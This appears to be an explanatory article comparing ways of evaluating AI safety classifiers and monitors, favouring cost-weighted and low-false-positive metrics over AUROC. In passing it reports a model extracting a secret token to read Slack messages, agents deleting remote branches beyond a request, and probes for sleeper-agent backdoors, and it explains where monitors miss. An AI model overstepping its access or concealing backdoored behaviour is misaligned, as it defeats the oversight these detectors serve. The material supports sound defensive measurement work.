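# Evaluating AI safety classifiers by decision utility rather than AUROC

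## What safety classifiers decide and how their errors are counted

An AI safety classifier, or detector, is a program that checks a language model's inputs and outputs for problems, such as a user seeking help with a weapon, a model lying about its work, or a wrong answer. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these classifiers on live traffic. A classifier takes one case (a prompt, an answer, an exchange, or the transcript of a longer session) and computes a score that rises with the likelihood of a problem. When a case scores above a cut-off that the developer picks, the system raises an alarm, which triggers some action.

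Researchers usually grade safety classifiers by AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. A deployed classifier uses a single cut-off, on traffic that is rarely harmful. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many true and false alarms it raises at that cut-off and on how serious each kind of mistake is, which depends mostly on what an alarm triggers.

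### What an alarm triggers

Misuse detectors screen for people who try to get dangerous help from a model. The obvious response to an alarm is to refuse, but a system can run a further check first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes text), scores every exchange. If the score is above the probe's cut-off, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the system refuses. In a month-long shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on it, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 55,000 and 500 exchanges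 per million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many more false alarms because each one uses only a little extra computation and users don't notice it.

Other misuse alarms reroute the request. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a less capable model answers when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, flags a request. The user may also pay for the blocked request, since Anthropic's help pages list biology among the categories in which it bills for refusals. OpenAI's action is much more severe. According to its developer documentation for GPT-5, the company cuts the individual user off from its models after a high-confidence violation, and it had no way to lift the block for a single user. The consequences of a false alarm therefore range from a fraction of a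 second of computing to the loss of a person's access.

Deception detectors screen the model itself. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, limit the target to statements that the model believes to be false. A true sentence can therefore be a positive case, and the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. The monitors that developers deploy cover more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that covers both deception and unauthorised actions, such as getting around access controls, and grades what it flags by severity. Inside the company, the monitoring system pages people who can stop the work. For customers, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the system may ask ChatGPT or Codex users to review the action before the model continues, and that tasks run through the programming interface stop. OpenAI acknowledges that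 this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Error detectors screen for wrong answers and mistaken actions, without assuming that anyone meant harm. When a detector flags an answer, the natural response for a question-answering system is to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors, so a false alarm means the system withholds a correct answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) scores a justified abstention as correct and counts an answer as a hallucination when the system should have abstained.

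Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks commands in place of the user in Claude Code, its programming agent. The classifier mainly targets honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, such as deleting remote branches when the user only asked for a tidy-up, though it would also block the same command from a misaligned model. After a block, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to intervene. Anthropic says a false alarm results in a single retry.

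### Four outcomes and three rates

Every case ends in one of four ways. A case that really is harmful, deceptive or wrong (a positive case) either raises an alarm, which makes it a true positive, or slips through as a false negative. A case with nothing wrong (a negative case) either raises a false alarm, a false positive, or passes quietly as a true negative. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the four counts, the three rates that matter most are

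$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or true-positive rate, is the share of positive cases that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms raised by positive cases. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out that a detector with high precision may miss most of the real risks, and that one with a high detection rate can have low precision if it also flags many harmless cases.

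Lowering the cut-off produces more alarms of both sorts, so the detection rate and the false-positive rate rise together. Anthropic's figures for auto mode give an idea of the trade between the two errors. The fast first stage, which Anthropic told to err towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocks. With it, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the misses rose to 17%, or about nine of the 52. (On so few cases, a 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.)

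Setting the cut-off therefore means choosing which error to prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A better detector can reduce one error without increasing the other, but a change in the number of alarms does not show that this has happened. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, reroutings fell by about 85% in its tests, but the company's only report about harmful requests was that the new classifier still generally fires on them.

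Two detectors' rates are comparable only if they are measured over the same units. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks at a cut-off that flags at most 5% of benign traces in the validation data. A chunk is one request, action or explanation, and a trace is a whole session, so the two percentages have different units. The unit matters because a long session offers many chances for a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a whole safe sequence as a false alarm if any step raises an alarm.

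The false-positive rate also varies with the kind of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports it separately for several kinds, including random long-context traffic and short prompts that tend to trigger false alarms. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of cheap models that sort web requests for a slower and more careful system, found a wider spread. One model escalated none of the benign requests sent to 11 of 21 web services, but 88% of those sent to another service, whose client kept sending a stray pair of brackets. Every count also relies on labels that may be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that an exact-match test can mark a valid answer wrong if it is missing from the list of accepted answers.

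### Two detectors and a million exchanges

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of cases in real use that are positive, is 0.1%. The developer is choosing between two misuse detectors, A and B, and has measured each at three cut-offs. The figures are invented but plausible. Since 999,000 exchanges are harmless, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 999 false alarms for either detector.

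| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful exchanges A catches | Precision of A | Harmful exchanges B catches | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 400 (40%) | 28.6% | 650 (65%) | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 700 (70%) | 6.5% | 750 (75%) | 7.0% |
| 10% | 99,900 | 980 (98%) | 1.0% | 850 (85%) | 0.8% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds strict, some 93 of every 100 alarms are false for either detector. The reason is the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to foresee unethical behaviour, uses the standard formula, which in the terms above reads

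$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

For detector A at the middle cut-off, this gives a precision of 0.0007 / (0.0007 + 0.00999), or 6.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, its precision at the same cut-off would be 98.6%. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right, is also misleading, because a detector that never raises an alarm would be right on 99.9% of the million exchanges, while detector A at the middle cut-off is right on 98.97%.

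Commercial products show the same effect. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a text-safety service, applied the service's measured error rates to a hypothetical platform where 1% of messages are harmful. In three of six categories, including bullying and social engineering, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct. The other three categories produced no false alarms, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English test cases, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct.

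In real traffic nobody knows the base rate in advance, and the number of alarms is a poor estimate of it. OpenAI ran its misalignment monitor on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and it flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs, or 0.063%, at the second-highest severity or above. The four cases that OpenAI describes look genuine; in one, the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. But a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.063% would also raise about 34 alarms if every run were harmless. The highest severity is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and so far the monitor has assigned it only by mistake or on synthetic tests. If no such cases occur in real traffic, every alarm there at that severity is false, however accurate the monitor is.

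The developer's choice of detector depends partly on what an alarm does. B catches 250 more harmful exchanges than A at the strictest cut-off and 50 more at the middle one, while A catches 130 more than B at the loosest. If an alarm means a refusal, the 99,900 refusals of harmless requests at the loosest cut-off may be unacceptable, and B looks better. If an alarm only starts a second check that uses few resources, a 10% false-positive rate is close to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated, and A could be a reasonable choice. But moving A from the middle to the loosest cut-off adds 89,910 false alarms for 280 more catches, or about 321 false alarms for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. The table doesn't include that figure, but net benefit, a measure from clinical research, builds it into the count.

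The same dilemma arises at realistic daily volumes, onto which *Escalate or Close* projected its models' error rates. Of 10,000 attacks, the model Jev would wrongly close 248 and ModernBERT 6,509. Jev would raise 30,969 false alarms a day, against 2,664 for ModernBERT. Compared with ModernBERT, Jev raises about four and a half more false alarms for each additional attack it catches. That is far fewer than detector A's 321, but catching more attacks this way still helps only if the slower system behind Jev can handle the load.

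Medicine faced this problem first because a risk score there also leads to a decision to act or not, and because many of the conditions doctors screen for are rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of how courts flag people as likely to commit violence, credits the statisticians Altman and Bland with showing that even sensitive and specific tests have poor precision for rare conditions. Clinical researchers went on to consider how much harm the errors do. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors often use a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.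 Cut-offs among clinicians from different countries ranged from 5%, or nineteen such operations for each malignant tumour, to 40%, or three for every two.

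## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

A research paper comparing detectors A and B would probably report a single number for each, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), rather than their detection rates at three cut-offs. A would score higher, with 0.972 to B's 0.911.

### The curve and its area

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of a detector's trade-offs between catching harm and raising false alarms. Each cut-off gives one point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. A cut-off above every score raises no alarms, so the curve starts at the lower left corner. As the cut-off falls, the curve climbs to the upper right corner, where every case raises an alarm. If a detector guesses at random, its curve follows the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. A perfect detector's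 curve goes straight up the left side and along the top, so the area under it is 1.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the ROC plot from post-war work on radar through psychology to radiology. Machine learning researchers adopted it after 1989. Popular classifiers of that period produced badly wrong probabilities, so a measure that depends only on ranking was useful to their developers.

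The area has a second meaning, which explains the ranking claim. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-).$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of a random positive case and $s^-$ that of a random negative one. On a test set with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases, the estimate is a count over all pairs:

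$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ > s_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ = s_j^-)\right].$$

Suppose two harmful exchanges score 0.9 and 0.7, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs, five are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.917.

Only three points are known on each of the curves for A and B. Adding the endpoints (0, 0) and (1, 1) and joining the points with straight lines divides the area under each curve into four strips. Each strip's area is its width times the average of the detection rates at its two ends.

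| False-positive rate | Area under A | Area under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.0050 | 0.0063 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.0756 | 0.0720 |
| 10% to 100% | 0.8910 | 0.8325 |
| Total (AUROC) | 0.9718 | 0.9111 |

(Straight lines treat all cases between two neighbouring cut-offs as ties, so the AUROC of the full scores would probably be a little higher for both.)

Almost all of A's lead in AUROC, 0.0585 out of 0.0606, comes from the last strip, where a detector raises between 99,900 and 999,000 false alarms per million exchanges. The region below a 1% false-positive rate can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A developer who replaced A with B would see AUROC fall by 0.06 while the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 40% to 65%. Partial AUROC, which keeps only part of the curve, is one attempt to correct for the small weight AUROC gives to low false-positive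 rates.

### What AUROC does not respond to

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because every pair has one positive and one negative case. If only 10 exchanges in a million were harmful instead of 1,000, detector A at its middle cut-off would catch 7 of them and still raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 6.5% to 0.07%, but its AUROC would stay at 0.972.

AUROC depends on the kinds of cases in the test set. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, and a researcher doubles the number of harmless test cases by adding easy ones that all score below every harmful case. Half of the harmful-harmless pairs now include an easy case, and the detector ranks all of those correctly, so the AUROC rises to 0.95 even though the detector is no better. A high AUROC on a test set full of easy harmless cases is therefore weak evidence that the detector will do well on traffic that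 contains hard ones.

AUROC also leaves out the consequences of errors. A pair of harmful and harmless requests counts the same whether the harmful one concerns a nerve agent or a mild insult, and whether a flag leads to a second check or a banned account.

Finally, AUROC stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every probability from ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, by 100. The AUROC would still be 0.91, but no patient could have a predicted risk above 1%, so a surgeon using the usual 10% cut-off would never choose advanced surgery. With the original probabilities, that cut-off identified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours in their data. A developer who picks the cut-off after seeing the scores can divide it by 100 too and get the same decisions. But if someone fixes the cut-off beforehand, or carries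 it over from another model or an earlier version, the decisions can get worse while AUROC stays the same.

### The argument against relying on AUROC

These gaps lead to an argument that AUROC cannot tell a developer whether to use a detector, or which one to use:

1. A detector in use acts at one cut-off.
2. The good it does depends on its errors at that cut-off, weighted by what each kind of error costs and by the base rate.
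3. AUROC averages over all cut-offs and contains neither weight.
4. So AUROC does not determine how much good a detector does, or which of two detectors does more.

The claim that a detector runs at a single cut-off is a simplification. Anthropic's two-stage system has two cut-offs, and OpenAI's monitor sorts its alarms by severity. A team that reads the 200 most suspicious transcripts each day has a cut-off that changes with the traffic. But each of these detectors operates at only a few points on its curve, or in a narrow stretch of it. The argument still holds because no developer uses the whole range from flagging nothing to flagging everything.

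The claim about costs and base rates can be written as a formula. With base rate $\pi$, and costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{false}}$ for a missed positive and a false alarm, the expected loss per case is

$$C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi\,(1-\text{detection rate}) \;+\; C_{\text{false}}\,(1-\pi)\,(\text{false-positive rate}).$$

The next table applies this to the million exchanges from the earlier example, using whichever of each detector's three cut-offs gives the lowest loss. Losses are given as multiples of the loss from one false alarm.

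| One miss is as bad as | Lowest loss with A | Lowest loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 6,999 | 4,499 |
| 100 false alarms | 39,990 | 34,990 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 119,900 | 249,900 |

B is the better choice if a miss is less bad than about 391 false alarms, and A is better if a miss is worse than that. If 1% of exchanges were harmful instead of 0.1%, A would become the better choice at about 39 false alarms. Neither AUROC changes with the share of harmful exchanges or with how bad a miss is.

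The formula treats every miss as equally harmful, though some missed requests are far more dangerous than others. It also assumes that the harm from each error simply adds up, but the false alarm that finally overwhelms a review team does more damage than the first of the day. Both problems make a detector's value harder to calculate, but they aren't reasons to return to AUROC, which has no terms for the harm of errors that could be corrected.

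If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that detector has the higher AUROC and, provided the developer sets the cut-off well, the lower loss at every base rate and every weighting of the two kinds of error. AUROC then ranks the two correctly, though it can't show that either is worth using. The ranking can be wrong only when the curves cross, as those of A and B do at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects crossings to be common because developers mostly compare similar classifiers. He cites an earlier comparison on ten datasets in which a single classifier dominated on only one of them.

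Real data contain such reversals. Flores and colleagues compared four breast cancer prediction models for deciding who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines put the cut-off for treatment between a 1.66% and a 3% risk. A model tuned for a 2% cut-off had a lower AUROC than the best-ranking model (0.591 versus 0.606), but its average loss over the relevant range was about 18% lower. All four models rank patients poorly, but a clinic that chose by AUROC would still have picked a model with a higher average loss.

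Two detectors can also have the same AUROC and perform differently at every cut-off. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) compared Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, with a GPT-4o-mini judge on deciding whether responses complied with harmful requests. On responses written by GPT-3.5, the two had equal AUROCs. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.790 and Jev's was 0.668. Using the best possible cut-off for Jev raised its agreement only to 0.688. Across responses from all four models in the data, Jev and the judge agreed with humans about equally well, so the gap on GPT-3.5 responses is weak evidence about which is better in general.

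### The cost weights inside AUROC

AUROC does contain cost weights, and this strengthens the case against it. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to an average loss over many possible costs, with the detector's scores determining how much weight each cost gets.

Take a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities, and let a false alarm cost $c$ and a miss $1-c$, so that $c$ runs from 0 to 1. For a case with probability $s$ of being harmful, raising an alarm has an expected cost of $c(1-s)$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $(1-c)s$. The two are equal when $s=c$, so the best cut-off is $c$ itself. Write $R(c)$ for the expected loss per case at that cut-off. Since the right value of $c$ is often unknown, one might average $R(c)$ over several values. If one draws those values from the scores that the detector gives to its own cases, the average is

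$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(s)] = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

For a given base rate, then, a higher AUROC means a lower average loss, but each detector gets its own set of costs.

About 90% of the million exchanges score below A's loosest cut-off, and 20 of these are harmful, or one for every 44,955 harmless ones. A's AUROC therefore puts 90% of its weight on the assumption that one miss is as bad as about 45,000 false alarms. Below B's loosest cut-off there are 150 harmful exchanges, so B's AUROC puts the same weight on the assumption that one miss is as bad as about 6,000. A developer can hardly believe both, because the harm from a missed weapons request doesn't depend on which classifier missed it. Hand compares ranking classifiers by AUROC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller.

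Both ratios are also far above 391, the point at which A overtakes B. When harm is rare, almost every case has a very low probability of harm, so AUROC gives most of its weight to cost ratios at which false alarms hardly matter. That weighting may suit a lightweight first-stage screen, but it is a strange way to judge a classifier that refuses requests or suspends accounts.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every classifier. When two models were compared on a small data set of bank customers, the one with the lower AUROC (0.567 against 0.591) had the higher H measure (0.038 against 0.035). Both gaps are small, and Hand admits that his default distribution is arbitrary.

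The main reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that the pairwise meaning of AUROC doesn't depend on the model, so Hand's objection applies only to people who use AUROC to measure the quality of decisions. They also reject his assumption that users always find the best cut-off, since the best one on validation data may not be the best in use. If a user instead sets the cut-off at the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs, and all values of $c$ are equally likely, then the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the costs have the same weights for every model.

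Flach and colleagues are right that one can read AUROC as a consistent average loss, but their reading assumes a user who draws the cut-off at random from the cases. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, object that such a user would be as likely to flag almost everything as almost nothing. A developer running a safety classifier would not choose a cut-off this way. Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal in its trial, and a cut-off drawn at random would flag that little only about once in 2,000 draws.

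### When AUROC is the right measure

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to separate positive from negative cases. Some critics fault it for leaving out costs, but Van Calster and colleagues see no reason why a measure of discrimination should include them. They write that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading", even when positive cases are rare. They also warn against confusing rarity with cost, because a condition can be rare without being serious. The version published in the *Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps AUROC among four essential items to report, along with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the probabilities in each outcome group.

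Discrimination is worth measuring because poor discrimination is hard to fix. Rescaling the probabilities can correct a model that overstates every risk, but it can't correct the order in which the model ranks cases. A low AUROC is therefore a reason to look for better inputs or a better model. This defence is consistent with the argument above. Van Calster and colleagues agree that no AUROC value is enough to show that a model is useful, and they say that even good discrimination and calibration don't establish that a model can guide decisions about surgery. Their disagreement with Hand is mainly about whether researchers will respect that limit.

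A more practical defence of AUROC is that researchers often don't know the cut-off. Guo and colleagues tested Jev on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of alignment failure, from sycophancy to power seeking, and made AUROC their primary metric because it "measures ranking independently of the threshold". This is reasonable for a study that covers so many failures and isn't tied to a particular deployment. On the 31 benchmarks where a single generic question could be used, Jev reached a median AUROC of 0.886 with that question, and on 25 of them it beat simple baselines based on word patterns and response length.

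Their other results show how much a user would still have to find out beyond AUROC. At a cut-off of 0.5, Jev's median F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, was 0.706. Fitting the cut-off to labelled examples from each benchmark raised it to 0.822 without changing the ranking. But the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On those with validated labels, the fitted cut-off did slightly worse than 0.5 (0.694 against 0.721).

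To determine when to use AUROC, Flores and colleagues sort uses of a classifier by whether each case gets its own decision or all cases compete for a fixed number of alarms, and by whether the cut-off is known when someone picks the model.

| | Each case decided on its own | Fixed quota of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut-off or quota known** | Net benefit; accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or detection rate within the quota |
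| **Cut-off or quota uncertain** | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or AUPRC |

AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against detection rate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and log loss is similar but punishes confident mistakes more. Flores and colleagues consider the lower left cell the most common situation in practice, and they propose versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over plausible trade-offs between misses and false alarms. A developer who doesn't know the exact cut-off, but knows that a miss is as bad as somewhere between 20 and 200 false alarms, can average over just that range, so not knowing the cut-off is a weaker reason to use AUROC than it seems.

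A survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify which metrics researchers report. More than half of the papers with binary classifiers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, used accuracy, and AUROC came second. At CHIL, a health conference, AUROC came first. The Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. The survey relies on a small model's reading and doesn't single out safety detectors, but a few misread papers couldn't explain the wide gap between the common and rare metrics.

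Most safety detectors that refuse or reroute requests belong in the left column, since blocking one exchange doesn't stop the system from blocking the next. Human review fits the right column better, because a team can read only a limited number of transcripts. A team that knows its capacity can count how many harmful cases the detector places within it. AUROC suits a researcher who publishes a detector for teams whose capacities are unknown. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUROC is coherent in that case, since every detector is evaluated at the same quotas.

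They still object to the range of quotas, and A and B show why. When harm is rare, AUROC almost equals the average share of harmful cases that reviewers would find if every review capacity from zero to all traffic were equally likely. B finds more harmful exchanges than A for any team that can review up to about 35,700 exchanges per million. A finds more only at larger capacities, which make up over 96% of the range that AUROC averages over.

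## Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, and other substitutes

Researchers who distrust AUROC often report the detection rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate instead. They set the cut-off so that, for example, 1% of the harmless test cases score above it, and measure the share of harmful cases that also do. At false-positive rates of both 0.1% and 1%, detector B has a higher detection rate than A, although its AUROC is lower.

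### From privacy attacks to sleeper agents

The practice came to AI safety from research on privacy. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers graded these attacks by averages such as accuracy and AUROC. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

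A real attack had a similar problem. It guesses that a record was in the training data (a "member") if the model's error on that record is small. On an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it detected no members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which is much less useful to an attacker.

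Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot, but three fifths of the width when the axis is logarithmic and runs from 0.001% to 100%. Random guessing still follows the diagonal on the logarithmic plot.

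*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked alignment researchers to do the same by reporting detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It was a response to Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, which presented linear probes that predict when a model with a hidden trigger is about to misbehave. The probes had AUROCs above 0.99. One of their developers then posted the detection rates, which appear in *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies*. The probes detected 96.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5% and 89.5% at 1%, but only 25.6% at 0.1%.

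The analogy with privacy is only partly right. Someone extracting training data loses little from a miss, as Carlini and colleagues note, whereas false positives make the extracted data less useful. For a misuse detector, a miss may be the worst outcome. A detector that catches 0.1% of weapons requests is nearly worthless, even though a privacy attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty is alarming. The better reason to care about low false-positive rates in AI safety is that almost all traffic is harmless, so even a small rate produces many false alarms.

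### Harmful-intent probes

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to twelve small language models, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts for each. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts. The three methods that learned from the labels each had an average AUROC above 0.96.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean detection rate at 1% false positives |
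|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between the class averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle from a fitted direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |

Llorente-Saguer stresses that the detection rates differ by more than ten times as much as the AUROCs. That comparison is a bit misleading, because AUROCs near 1 have little room to differ. The shortfall from a perfect AUROC roughly doubles from the best method to the worst (0.018 to 0.038), and so does the share of harmful prompts missed (20% to 39%). Both measures also rank the methods the same way.

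Results for individual models and classifiers are stronger evidence. With the class-averages method, the detection rate ranged from 53.0% to 86.9% across the twelve models, while AUROC ranged only from 0.958 to 0.989. The two metrics also sometimes ranked detectors in opposite orders. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The angle-based probe on one Qwen model had a lower AUROC, 0.915, but caught 45.7%.

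The most worrying case for a developer is reusing a probe on a new version of a model. When Llorente-Saguer applied a probe fitted to the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version, AUROC was still 0.922, but the detection rate was only 17.5%. A probe fitted to the instruction-tuned version had a detection rate of about 75%. A developer who checked only AUROC after fine-tuning might have kept the old probe.

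These detection rates are imprecise. One percent of 750 benign prompts is seven or eight, so a few odd ones can move the cut-off a long way, and the 95% interval for the 53.0% figure runs from 33.0% to 62.4%. Certifying much lower false-positive rates takes far more benign prompts. A third of the benign prompts also came from a set designed to resemble harmful ones, so the 1% false-positive rate on this mixture doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. Llorente-Saguer therefore asks researchers to state what their benign data contain.

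### Precision when harm is rare

At a 1% false-positive rate, only 6.5% of detector A's alarms were true, and catching far more of the harm barely helps. Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful exchanges at the same false-positive rate, still with 0.1% of exchanges harmful. In a million exchanges it raises 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is

$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9.0\%.$$

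Catching the last 1% of harmful exchanges would raise the share of alarms that are true only to 9.1%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true.

Carlini and colleagues preferred the two error rates to precision because precision depends on the base rate, which is often unknown. Error rates make results easier to compare between papers, but someone still has to convert them to precision before relying on an alarm. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) did this for the attack that Carlini and colleagues had introduced, in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They assumed that at most 10% of candidate records were members, and they set the cut-off on stand-in models because a real attacker wouldn't have labelled data from the target. The false-positive rates then missed their intended values, and precision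 often fell from near-perfect to much lower. The set of records flagged at extremely low false-positive rates also changed a lot between training runs. A detector's developer has better data than an attacker, but a cut-off chosen on test data can also miss its intended false-positive rate when traffic differs from the test set.

### The exchange rate behind a fixed limit

Choosing a limit on the false-positive rate implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and the implied judgment depends on the base rate. If the sleeper-agent probe screens a million cases and 0.1% are positive, raising the limit from 0.1% to 1% adds 639 catches and 8,991 false alarms, or about 14 false alarms per extra catch. Raising it again to 5% adds only 73 catches and 39,960 false alarms, or 544 per extra catch. Of the three limits, 1% is therefore best if a miss is between 14 and 544 times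 as bad as a false alarm. This range is very different at other base rates.

| Base rate | A 1% limit is the best of the three if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 to 0.5 false alarms |
| 10% | 0.1 to 5 false alarms |
| 1% | 1.4 to 54 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 14 to 544 false alarms |
| 0.01% | 141 to 5,443 false alarms |

For a smooth ROC curve with decreasing slope, the range shrinks to a single value. If $\pi$ is the base rate and $m$ is the slope of the curve at the chosen limit, that limit minimises the expected loss only when

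$$\frac{\text{harm of a miss}}{\text{harm of a false alarm}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\, m}.$$

The objection from decision theory is that a limit researchers choose by convention has no justification of its own. The harm done by a missed weapons request doesn't grow tenfold when such requests become ten times rarer, but a developer who keeps a 1% limit on false positives at every base rate acts as if it did. Van Calster and colleagues make a similar point about reasonable-sounding rules such as finding at least 90% of cancers, which can require very different cut-offs on a patient's risk depending on the base rate and the false-positive rate.

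The best reply is that some limits reflect a real constraint. A company might decide that it will lose customers if it wrongly refuses more than one harmless request in a thousand, which is a false-positive rate of 0.1% whatever the base rate. Human review is similar when harm is rare. A team that can read 10,000 alarms per million exchanges has a limit close to 1%, because nearly all of the alarms will be false. (If 5% of exchanges were harmful, true alarms alone could overwhelm the team, and a quota on all alarms would make more sense.) The implied weight of a miss still changes with the base rate, but here it reflects how few wrongful refusals the company can allow or how many alarms the team can read.

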